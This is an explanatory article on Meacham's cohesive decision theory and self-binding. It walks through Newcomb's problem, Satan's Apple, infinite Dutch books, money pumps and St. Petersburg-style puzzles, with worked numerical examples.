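# Cohesive decision theory and acting on earlier plans

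## What does it mean to be bound to an earlier plan?

Cohesive decision theory is a rule for rational choice that the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. On the standard view, an agent should choose, at each moment, the act with the best prospects given her beliefs and values at that moment. Under Meacham's rule, she should instead perform the act that the best plan assigns to her situation. A plan assigns an act to every situation she might face, and her initial beliefs and values determine which plan is best.

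The proposal came out of a dispute about agents who make a series of choices, each sensible at the time, that lead to a disaster they could see coming. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes such agents and points out that they would escape if they could bind themselves, that is, commit now and irrevocably to a future course of action. It concludes that they are perfectly rational and merely lack this useful ability. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) replies that other decision rules would have spared them without it. Judging between the two sides requires an exact account of binding, which uses some concepts from standard decision theory.

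### Credence, utility and updating

An agent's credence in a possibility is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Her credences obey the laws of probability. Her utilities are numbers that measure how much she values each possibility.

Utilities have to carry more information than an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday destination who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far apart these options are for her, we ask what chance of Cardiff would make her indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5. The zero and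 the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps reflect her preferences.

Credences change as evidence comes in, and the usual rule for changing them is conditionalization. It relies on conditional credence. An agent's credence in B conditional on A is her credence in both together divided by her credence in A (which must be above zero):

cr(B | A) = cr(A and B) / cr(A)

In Fusco's formulation in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, conditionalization requires an agent who learns exactly E to adopt her old credences conditional on E as her new credences. Suppose she is about to roll a fair die, and her credence in a six is 1/6. If she then learns only that the number rolled is even, her credence in a six rises to 1/3 and her credence in a five falls to zero. She no longer considers the odd numbers in her calculations, although a plan she made before the roll would have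 had to allow for them.

### Two readings of expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihoods. These likelihoods must depend on the act. Studying makes passing more likely, and a student overlooks this if she reasons that studying is wasted effort because she will either pass anyway or fail anyway. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a numerical version of this case. Passing has utility 1 if the student studies and 5 if she does not, and failing has utility −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

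Meacham writes the general formula for an act a like this:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w), summing over all possible worlds w

A possible world is a complete way things might be, and u(w) is the utility of world w. The expression cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the agent's credence in w on the supposition that she performs a. Standard decision theory requires her to perform an act whose expected utility, by her current credences and utilities, is at least as high as that of any alternative. Meacham takes it as an account of which acts she ought to perform, not how she should reason her way to them.

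There are two ways to fill the placeholder. One is to let cr(w : a) be her credence in w conditional on a. The formula then gives evidential expected utility, and the theory is evidential decision theory. In effect, she evaluates an act by how good she would expect the world to be if she learned that she was going to perform it.

If cr(w : a) is her credence in w *imaged* on a, the formula gives causal expected utility and the theory is causal decision theory. Conditioning throws out the worlds in which she does not perform a and scales up her credence in the rest in proportion. Imaging instead moves the credence of each world in which she does not perform a to the nearest world in which she does, meaning the one that differs only as much as the act requires.

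Fusco uses a watch to illustrate the difference between conditioning and imaging. Learning that one owns a Rolex and not a Timex is good evidence that one is rich, so conditioning on owning the Rolex raises the credence in being rich. Imaging on owning it lowers that credence, because acquiring a Rolex costs a great deal of money. Fusco also identifies the formal feature of imaging that matters most for choice, which is that if an agent is certain her act has no causal influence on some state of the world, imaging on the act does not change her credence in that state.

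### Newcomb's problem

The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions. The standard case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and she can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

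Say that her utilities are proportional to money and that, whatever she does, she is 95 per cent confident that the prediction matches it. Say also that she starts out evenly divided about what she will do. Four kinds of world are then in play, and the two suppositions treat them differently:

| World | Initial credence | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
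| Takes one box, million inside | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, nothing inside | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, million inside | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, nothing inside | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The evidential calculation uses the third column. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes one box.

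The causal calculation uses the last column. Her act cannot change what is in the box, so the credence in each two-box world moves to the one-box world with the same contents, and the chance of a million stays at one half. Taking one box has an expected value of 500,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. A different initial credence that the million was there would change both totals, but taking both boxes would still be worth 1,000 more.

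Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One side points out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. The other side replies that the contents are already fixed, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw.

Even a committed two-boxer can accept that it would have been good to be disposed to take one box when the predictor made its prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a view like this, on which it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes.

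### Choosing an act and choosing a plan

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face over time. It starts from a single point, the root, and splits at each choice into one branch for each available act. Earlier choices can affect which later ones she faces. In Meacham's precise version, each branching point, or node, has a decision problem, which consists of the agent's credences and utilities at that point and the acts available to her.

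A plan covers a whole decision tree, while an act is a single branch chosen at the agent's current node. Meacham calls a complete plan a *comprehensive strategy*, a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. A decision problem includes the agent's credences, so a plan can assign her different acts depending on what she has learned.

An example shows how the two kinds of choice normally relate. A walker will hear a weather forecast and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence that rain will be forecast is 0.4. After a forecast of rain her credence in rain would be 0.8, and after a dry forecast it would be 0.1. Carrying the umbrella has utility 6 in any weather. Going without has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

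If we evaluate each act separately, she should carry the umbrella after a forecast of rain, because carrying it scores 6 and going without scores 2. She should leave it behind after a dry forecast, because carrying it still scores 6 but going without scores 9.

Now suppose she chooses a plan before she hears the forecast. She has four plans to choose from, since there are two possible forecasts and two acts for each. Carrying the umbrella only after a forecast of rain scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8. Never carrying it scores 6.2, always carrying it scores 6, and carrying it only after a dry forecast scores 4.4. The best plan consists of exactly the acts she would have chosen one at a time.

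The best plan and the best individual acts agree here because each forecast contributes its own term to a plan's total, so improving her act after one forecast improves the whole plan. This holds only if the two branches are separate. If someone had predicted what she would do after a dry forecast and arranged her prospects after a rainy one accordingly, the best act after a dry forecast could leave her worse off after a rainy one. Agreement can also fail when there are infinitely many choices, as in Satan's Apple, a puzzle in which Eve may accept or refuse each of infinitely many slices of an apple. Being bound makes a difference when the best plan includes an act that looks inferior at the time of acting.

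### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two abilities that "binding" could refer to. In the first sense, an agent who can bind herself has additional acts available, each of which leads to the outcome that some course of action would have led to. In the second sense, she has no more options than anyone else, but she always carries out the plans she forms because she has more resolve than other people.

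Meacham defines the first notion precisely using what he calls the *binding closure* of a decision tree. The closure adds new acts to each node, one for every comprehensive strategy. Each new act has the outcome the agent would have reached by following that strategy from that node onwards, so choosing it in effect takes her to the end of the tree. An agent can bind herself in the first sense if and only if her tree already contains all these acts. In the walker's case, the closure would let her settle the umbrella question before the forecast, in any of the four ways, and leave her with nothing to decide afterwards.

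An outcome that the agent reaches by skipping has a different history from one that she reaches step by step, so Meacham's definition requires only that the two be the same in the respects that matter. He also allows for *partial* binding, in which the agent binds herself for some situations and stays free in others. A partially binding act leads to a copy of the original tree without the branches that conflict with the commitment.

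Meacham argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the first notion. They hold that agents who follow standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves. Suppose that binding were only willpower. If an agent planned to do what standard theory requires at each step, she would act just as she would without willpower and get the same result. If she planned to do something that standard theory forbids, and carried out the plan, she would no longer be following standard theory. Either way, willpower does not help agents who follow standard theory. Extra options do help them, because a binding act can itself have the highest expected utility when the agent chooses it.

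The wording of the earlier paper mostly supports him. Arntzenius and colleagues write that an Eve who can bind herself has more than two options at the first slice, and that once she has set her course she has no future decisions to make. They argue that a plan she could still revise would not help her, since she would have a compelling reason to revise it at the next slice. But one of their examples of a capacity to bind fits less well, because the ability to form a plan and turn oneself into someone who "will unreflectively follow it" sounds a good deal like strength of character.

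The two readings are closer than they look, however. The argument depends on whether the agent still has a choice to make at the later time. Schwarz describes a future self who no longer decides on the basis of the information and goals she has at that time and would "simply execute your plan". If resolve works like that, the resolute agent makes her only real choice at the start, and her situation has the structure of the first notion, whatever psychological mechanism produces it. Meacham concedes this in a note, where he says that one might model an agent with an iron will as choosing an act that leads straight to the plan's outcome. His argument against the willpower reading works only if the resolute agent still chooses, later on, to do as she planned.

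### Binding without a change of values

The most familiar story about binding is Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song and also to get home alive. He knows that once he hears it he will want only to reach the singers, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In the terms above, he binds himself partially, because the ropes remove the branch on which he heads for the rocks and leave the rest of the voyage open. He needs the ropes because his utilities will change during the song, and heading for the rocks would be the best available act by his new utilities.

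Arntzenius and colleagues describe this use of binding as old news. Their own cases concern agents whose values stay the same and who remain rational at every step, but who would still gain by binding themselves. Meacham distinguishes the cases more finely, since an agent may also distrust her later self about matters of fact. In his example, someone knows that a coin landed heads and knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet. Like Ulysses, she has an obvious reason to want her earlier standpoint to prevail, because her later credences will be worse than her present ones.

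Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, whose utilities do not change, and who are nearly certain that they will follow their decision rule. Such an agent's later self wants the same things as her earlier self and has all of the earlier self's evidence, possibly with more. Eve, for example, likes apple as much at the hundredth slice as at the first, and has forgotten nothing in between.

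## How can a series of sound choices ruin a rational agent?

A series of choices can defeat a person's purposes even when each choice seems to serve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem. Often the person has made some kind of mistake. In a puzzle discussed by Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers Donald, who has just arrived in Purgatory, two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell. Donald accepts. Each evening, as he is about to leave Hell, God offers him two further days in Heaven for one further day in Hell. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. Donald errs by judging each deal as if it were the only one, without asking which later deals he will accept.

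Eve, in Satan's Apple, does not make this mistake. She looks ahead, reasons correctly about every slice, and is ruined anyway.

### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and continues without end. He offers Eve the first slice after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he has made infinitely many offers by the end of the second minute. In Meacham's version, the first slice has a utility of 1/2 for Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the whole apple 1. If she accepts infinitely many slices, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which has a utility of −10. She faces no penalty for accepting any finite number, and she knows all of this in advance.

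Refusing every slice gives her 0. Taking the first ten and no others gives her 1023/1024, or about 0.999. Taking all of them gives her 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan urges her to consider the slices one by one. Suppose that the other slices she takes are worth s in total. Her utility then depends on slice n as follows:

| Other slices taken | She takes slice n | She refuses slice n |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | s + 1/2ⁿ | s |
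| Infinitely many | s + 1/2ⁿ − 10 | s − 10 |

In both rows she does better by taking the slice. If she takes only finitely many others, she can take one more without losing Eden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has already lost Eden, but slice n still gives her more apple. Taking slice n therefore *dominates* refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever else she does. Since n could be any number, Satan concludes that she should take every slice.

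### Choosing all the slices at once

Suppose first that Eve makes a single decision by handing Satan a complete list of the slices she accepts and refuses, which Arntzenius and colleagues call a profile. Satan's argument then contains a plain error, although the same reasoning is valid whenever there are finitely many options.

Their example of the valid case is a man choosing an outfit for a party. He has finitely many shoes, socks and trousers, and his green trousers go better than any of his others with every combination of shoes and socks. Because he has finitely many outfits, at least one has the highest utility. He could improve any outfit without the green trousers by switching to them, so every best outfit includes them, and he ought to wear them.

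The proof works only if there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best profile. She can improve any profile with finitely many slices by adding one, and any profile with infinitely many by refusing every slice. Since every profile can be improved, showing that a profile would be better with slice 1 does not rule that profile out.

If Satan cuts only ten slices and Eve loses Eden by taking all ten, the dominance claim is false, because when she has the other nine, the last slice adds about 0.001 to her utility but triggers a loss of 10. In a finite version with a penalty like this, some slice must trigger the penalty. With infinitely many slices, her utility climbs from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and on towards 1 as she adds them in order. Taking them all leaves her with −9, but no single slice causes the drop.

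Arntzenius and colleagues draw the first of their two theses from this case. An agent who must settle infinitely many offers at once is not rationally required to accept every offer for which accepting dominates refusing. She should compare whole profiles of choices instead.

That still leaves the question of which profile to pick. They compare Eve to someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If a longer life is always better, each choice is worse than some other, so there is no answer to what the person should choose, although two years is better than one. Meacham prefers a rule that still provides guidance. When no act is best but the expected utilities have a least upper bound, an agent may perform any act whose expected utility is within some very small distance of that bound. Eve's bound is 1, so if the permitted distance were one thousandth, she could stop after ten slices.

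### Choosing one slice at a time

In Satan's original offer, however, Eve decides about slice 1, then about slice 2, and so on. If she can bind herself, this makes little difference, because she can commit at the start to the first million slices and no others. If she cannot, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones.

Suppose she is sure that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. Then she is choosing between −9 and 0, and should refuse. Satan compared taking and refusing while holding her other choices fixed, but here they depend on her first choice. His argument works only with the extra premise that her present choice has no influence on her future choices.

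How strict this premise has to be is easy to calculate. Let d be the amount by which taking slice n, rather than refusing it, raises the probability that she ends up with infinitely many slices. Leaving aside any effect on how much other apple she eats, taking the slice is better only if its value exceeds the added risk:

1/2ⁿ > 10 × d

d must be below 0.05 for the first slice and below about 0.0001 for the tenth. No fixed amount of influence satisfies the condition for every slice, because the slices shrink while the penalty stays the same. The influence must be zero or shrink at least as fast as the apple does. Someone whose choices form habits does not meet this condition, so the case in which Eve must ruin herself is much narrower than it appears in the story.

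The case is still possible. If Eve is certain at every slice that her present choice will not influence the others, causal decision theory requires her to take each one. An evidential theorist might also worry that, because the choices are so alike, taking one slice could be a sign that she will take the rest. Meacham therefore stipulates that she regards her choices as evidentially independent too, and both versions of standard decision theory then lead her to −9.

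As explained in the previous section, a plan does not save her if she remains free to revise it, because the next slice is always worth something and refusing it does not protect her from any harm.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. This is the basis of their second thesis, that rational people who cannot bind themselves may suffer because of that inability rather than any irrationality. Meacham generalizes this idea as the Binding Principle, according to which a bad result does not count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

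### The advisors

To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisors. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one slice. They all decide at the same time and care only about Eve.

Advisor 37 is certain that he cannot affect what the others do. We can even suppose that they have all decided already. If they have accepted finitely many slices, his slice does Eve no harm. If they have accepted infinitely many, she will lose Eden anyway, and his slice is a small consolation. Either way, he should accept. Every other advisor is in the same position, so Eve ends up with all the slices, and it is hard to say which advisor made a mistake.

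An evidential theorist can answer that if advisor 37 thinks the others reason much as he does, refusing his slice makes him more confident that they are refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that, as causal decision theorists, they cannot count this as a reason, because his refusal does not cause the others to refuse.

The example shows that well-meaning, rational parties can fail to coordinate. It supports the verdict on Eve only if her successive choices relate to one another in the way separate people's choices do. One could accept that no advisor is to blame and still think that a single person who decides on all the slices is responsible for the result in a way that no advisor is.

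### Fred and the norms on sequences

Arntzenius and colleagues reject that thought because they deny that there are irreducibly global norms of rationality. Such a norm would apply to a sequence of decisions, and the sequence could violate it even if each decision in it was rational. They argue that these norms could not motivate anyone to act, since people only face particular decisions at particular times. On their view, if each of an agent's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticizing her.

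In one test case, Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions. He wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often, and nothing otherwise. He cannot commit himself in advance, and he is certain that what he says on one occasion will not affect what he says later. No single answer determines whether he wins, so he is indifferent between "0" and "1" each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

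Unlike Eve, Fred could have acted otherwise at each step without any loss. It seems absurd that he should win nothing when the prize was so easy to get, and a believer in global norms can say that his sequence of answers was irrational although no single answer was. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the story leaves out whether Fred could form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and whether that intention would make him more likely to win. If both are true, his failure to form it was a particular irrational decision. If he could not form the intention, or formed it and was unlucky, he did nothing irrational.

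An intention of this sort would not do the same for Eve, because she has a reason to go on when she reaches the slice at which she meant to stop. Fred has no reason to abandon his intention and say "0" when he comes to say "1".

The argument against global norms is also limited, because it excludes only norms that apply solely to sequences of choices. Perhaps a norm must guide particular decisions if it is to guide anyone, but Meacham's cohesive decision theory does this. It selects what an agent should do now by evaluating whole plans, so it still prescribes what Eve should do about slice 1, then slice 2, and so on.

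### Trouble in St. Petersburg

Satan's Apple involves no chance. The next puzzle, which Arntzenius and colleagues take from work by Vann McGee, has the same structure but concerns bets. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an infinite list of bets on when that will happen. Bill values money linearly, so that each extra dollar adds the same utility. The first three bets are:

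| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1/2 × 3 = $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | −1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 9 = $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | −1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 21 = $0.125 |

In all other cases the bets are void. Ivan creates each new bet by doubling the previous loss and adding $2, and doubling the previous gain and adding $3. The chance that the coin never lands tails is zero, so the possible loss on bet 1 does not reduce its expected value. From bet 3 onwards, each bet has half the expected value of the one before. All the bets are favourable, and their expected values add up to $2.

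Bill accepts all the bets, and Ivan asks him for a dollar without tossing the coin. If the coin first lands tails on toss 1, Bill gains $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it first lands tails on toss 2, he gains $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. Each bet's possible loss is one dollar more than the previous bet's gain, so he loses a dollar overall whichever toss is the first to land tails. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on bet 1.

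To see what happened to the $2, suppose that Bill takes only the first ten bets. He loses $1 if the coin lands tails before toss 10, which is very likely. But there is a 1/1024 chance that the first tails is on toss 10, and then he wins $3,069 because there is no eleventh bet to cancel it. His expected gain is just under $2, and nearly all the value comes from that unlikely outcome. Each extra bet cancels the previous jackpot and puts a larger one on the next toss. When he takes all the bets, a later bet cancels each jackpot.

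If Bill must decide on all the bets at once, he faces the same problem as Eve in choosing a profile. Taking none is better than taking all, and taking some finite number is better still, but no finite number is best. Some selections have no expected value. If he takes only the odd-numbered bets, for example, the sum that should give their expected value keeps switching between positive and negative amounts without converging.

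One common response to such puzzles is to require that a rational agent's utilities have an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues resist this with the counterexample of Methuselah, who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however slim, to a sure dollar if the life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and they imply that his utilities have no limit.

They also argue that unlimited utilities do not cause the problem. If each of Ivan's bets is split into small ones, each with a possible loss of $1 and a possible gain of more than $2, and every small bet is offered to a different person, people with ordinary, bounded utilities will accept, and Ivan still collects a sure dollar. Chance is not needed either. If infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0, and friend n hands $n to friend n − 1, everyone is a dollar richer. Satan's Apple is a simpler example, since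 nothing in it has a utility above 1 or below −10.

### Two Tickets to Paradise

The puzzles so far involve infinitely many offers, but in the next one the agent faces only two offers, with infinitely many possible outcomes.

A lottery has fixed the dollar values of two tickets, A and B. Each value is a power of two, and one ticket is always worth exactly twice as much as the other. The chances are symmetrical: for each n, the probability that A is worth 2ⁿ and B is worth twice that is 1/8 × (3/4)ⁿ, and the probability of the reverse is the same. It follows that if someone learns the value of one ticket and it is more than $1, the other is worth double with a probability of 3/7 and half with a probability of 4/7. On average the other ticket is worth

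3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 8/7

of the known value. If the known ticket is worth $1, the other is certain to be worth $2. Whichever ticket she learns about, and whatever it turns out to be worth, she will expect the other to be worth more.

The game has two rounds. In the first, the officials tell her the value of A and let her pay one cent to receive B − A. If B − A is negative, she owes the difference. They then erase her memory of A's value, but not of her choice. In the second round, they tell her the value of B and let her pay one cent to receive A − B.

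Suppose A is worth $4. She expects B to be worth about $4.57, so she pays. In the second round she learns that B is worth $8. She now expects A to be worth about $9.14, so she pays again. The two differences cancel, and she has lost two cents. If she had declined both times, she would have lost nothing, and she could see this before the game began. She may have planned to pay only once, but keeping to that plan in the second round means passing up what looks like a gain of more than a dollar.

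Arntzenius and colleagues ask how anyone could fault her reasoning in either round. The erased memory is not essential to the example, though a critic might point to it because Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget evidence. In a second version of the game, two friends sit in separate rooms and have agreed to split the proceeds equally. One learns the value of A, the other learns the value of B, and each has the same choice as before. Nobody forgets anything and their interests coincide, yet each has reason to pay, and if both do, they lose two cents together. Agreeing to decline would not help them unless the agreement was binding or they valued keeping agreements for its own sake. Gretel, another of the paper's characters, is a single person with an intact memory, and she also loses money for certain on two bets about where a dart has landed.

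### Why a sure loss need not show irrationality

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue for rules of rational belief. For example, if someone's credences break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her, and this is supposed to show that her credences are defective.

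Losing money is not in itself irrational, so the argument needs to explain how the loss shows that the agent is irrational. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, the best explanation is that her judgements conflict. Their Bet Agglomeration Principle states that anyone who judges every bet in a package favourable on its own is committed to judging the whole package favourable. The agent has made this commitment by judging each bet favourable, but she can easily deduce that the package is bound to lose.

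Arntzenius and colleagues object that the corresponding principle is false for deals that involve no chance. Eve is right to judge each slice worth taking, whatever she does about the others, but this does not commit her to thinking she should take them all. If infinitely many good deals can make a bad package, there is no reason to think infinitely many good bets cannot, so an agent can consistently favour each bet and reject the package. They conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, whatever force they have in finite ones.

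This also affects *countable additivity*, a disputed rule of probability. Under this rule, when infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be listed one after another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. In one example, God is about to pick one planet from an infinite list, and the angel Gabriel considers every planet equally likely, each with an infinitesimal chance. His credences violate the rule. For each n, Satan offers him a bet that costs him $2 if God picks planet n and pays him 1/2ⁿ dollars otherwise. Gabriel accepts them all. He must lose $2 on exactly one bet, and his winnings on the rest come to less than $1. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that this guaranteed loss, an infinite Dutch book, is no reason to call Gabriel's credences or Bill's unlimited utilities irrational.

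Their argument about agglomeration does not cover every case in their paper. The ticket game contains only two bets, too few for their number to explain how favourable bets can make an unfavourable package. For that game they rely on the other thesis, that the player is rational but unable to bind herself.

### Exploitation without a flaw in the preferences

A *money pump* is similar to a Dutch book but exploits an agent's preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she had at the start. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality has to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the decision problem in advance.

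In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek argue that Eve is a problem for these arguments. Her preferences contain no cycle, since they follow from a list of numbers. But she would pay to exchange the profile "all the slices" for "none", then "none" for "slice 1", then "slice 1" for "slices 1 and 2", and so on. Each step is an improvement, yet the series converges on "all the slices", which she paid to get rid of. This happens because of what Bartha and colleagues call discontinuity at infinity, meaning that the utility of the limit is far below the limit of the utilities.

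They consider two ways to protect Eve. One is binding, which Arntzenius and colleagues recommend. Oddly, Eve is then forbidden to take every slice if she can bind herself but required to take every slice if she cannot, even though her beliefs about apples and her desires are the same in both cases.

The other is deliberational dynamics, which Brian Skyrms set out in 1990. An agent begins with provisional probabilities for her own acts, works out which act looks better given those probabilities, shifts some probability towards it, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. The hope is that if Eve thinks about her own likely choices in this way, she will settle on stopping somewhere.

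For this analysis, Bartha and colleagues use a simpler game in which Eve takes slices in order until she stops, and she loses Eden only if she never stops. For each slice, she has a provisional probability of taking it if she gets that far. If she has enough doubt about taking later slices to be sure of stopping eventually, the present slice is safe, and her probability of taking it rises. If she has so little doubt that she will probably never stop, refusing looks better from some slice onwards, and her probability of taking those slices falls. Bartha and colleagues prove that the process can settle only when each probability is exactly 0 or 1.

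These resting points do not give Eve a good reason to stop. Suppose she is certain that she would take the first 99 slices and refuse the hundredth. If she also expects to refuse a later slice, the hundredth is safe and she ought to take it. If she instead expects to take every later slice, refusing the hundredth makes sense. But then she ought also to refuse the hundred-and-first if she reached it, and she is certain that she would take it. Either way, at least one of her expectations conflicts with her own calculation, and it persists only because the updating rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. The simpler game is also easier for Eve because refusing one slice is enough to keep her in Eden, which is not true in Satan's original game.

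Bartha and colleagues conclude that if neither binding nor deliberation solves the problem, money-pump arguments are invalid. A defender could respond as Arntzenius and colleagues do for Dutch books, by giving up the infinite arguments and keeping the finite ones.

### Two choices and an infinite prospect

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that this retreat is harder than it looks. In their example, Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. If it paid only for heads within the first n tosses, it would be worth n dollars to her, since each toss adds one dollar to the expected value. The full ticket is therefore worth more to her than any finite sum, although it is certain to pay a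 finite sum.

A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and another ticket of the same type, based on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she reads that the stranger's ticket has turned out to be worth $16. She would now be giving up a ticket worth more than any finite sum for $116, so she goes home, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth. She made only two choices and forgot nothing, yet staying at home was certain to leave her better off than going and keeping her ticket.

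A more far-sighted Lin would predict all this and stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a case in which she goes wrong too. This time the stranger is coming to her. He will tell her what her ticket pays, then offer her his ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. She knows that once she hears the number, whatever it is, she will accept. That trade looks bad to her now, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She has paid to avoid learning what her ticket is worth, when she could have met him, declined the trade and kept both the ticket and the $50.

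Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle concerns a finite or infinite list of possibilities, each with positive probability, exactly one of which must be true. If an agent would consider one option at least as good as another whichever possibility she learned was true, the principle requires her to consider it at least as good already. For finite lists, this is essentially Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a central part of orthodox expected utility theory.

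They use the case to separate two arguments in the 2004 paper. The first is that nobody can blame an agent for choosing a strategy that is worse than another when every strategy is worse than some other. This argument depends on infinity, but it does not excuse Lin, because no strategy open to her was certain to beat staying at home. The second is that the agent reasoned faultlessly at each stage and merely lacked control over her later self. This would excuse Lin, but it has nothing to do with infinity. It would equally excuse an agent who violated Savage's finite principle and lost money in a finite game, so it would undermine one of the main arguments for expected utility theory, the orthodox theory that Arntzenius and colleagues set out to defend.

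Russell and Isaacs explore the alternative of counting preferences like Lin's as irrational. They show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle leads to a condition they call Limitedness, which rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Both Lin's and Methuselah's preferences violate this condition. They find that consequence hard to accept, since Methuselah's wish for a longer life seems reasonable to them, and they admit that they are "not sure what to think".

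Limitedness would also fail to prevent Eve's ruin. Her utilities lie between −10 and 1, and she learns nothing between one slice and the next. She is ruined because she must make infinitely many choices, and no restriction on how much she may value the outcomes changes that.

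## Does the inability to bind oneself excuse the decision rule?

No limit on Eve's utilities would save her, so the defence of standard decision theory has to rest on her inability to bind herself. According to Meacham's Binding Principle, the general form of this defence, a counterintuitive result of a theory of decision making does not count against the theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

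Arntzenius and colleagues do not state this principle in their 2004 paper. Meacham draws it from their discussion and reports that they confirmed his reading in correspondence.

Elga, one of those authors, pointed out that the principle needs a caveat. Imagine a rule that requires an agent to maximize expected utility if she can bind herself and to minimize it if she cannot. The rule is terrible only for agents who cannot bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham therefore suggests restricting the principle to rules of the *standard form*, whose prescriptions depend only on the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. These three things do not determine whether she can bind herself, which depends on her whole decision tree.

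The restriction may still be too loose. On Meacham's definition, binding always adds acts to a node, so an agent choosing between just two different outcomes, with one act leading to each, cannot bind herself. A rule that minimized expected utility in exactly those choices, and maximized it everywhere else, would have the standard form, and the principle would excuse it. A defender could add a further clause against such rules, but the need for clauses suggests that "it only happens to agents who cannot bind themselves" is not the real excuse. Standard theory looks more excusable than these invented rules because its advice about each single act is sensible.

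### Rules that recommend other rules

The principle would excuse other results besides Eve's ruin. It also affects the debate over which agents end up richer and a test that Brian Skyrms proposed in 1982. Choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so the test applies a rule to the question of which rule to adopt, and sometimes the rule recommends a competitor.

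Meacham makes the test precise using perspectives, which are pairs of credences and utilities. Given a rule and a perspective, we can work out which plans describe how a follower of the rule might actually behave, and which plans the rule ranks highest from that perspective. The rule is *self-recommending* from the perspective if all the plans in the first set are also in the second.

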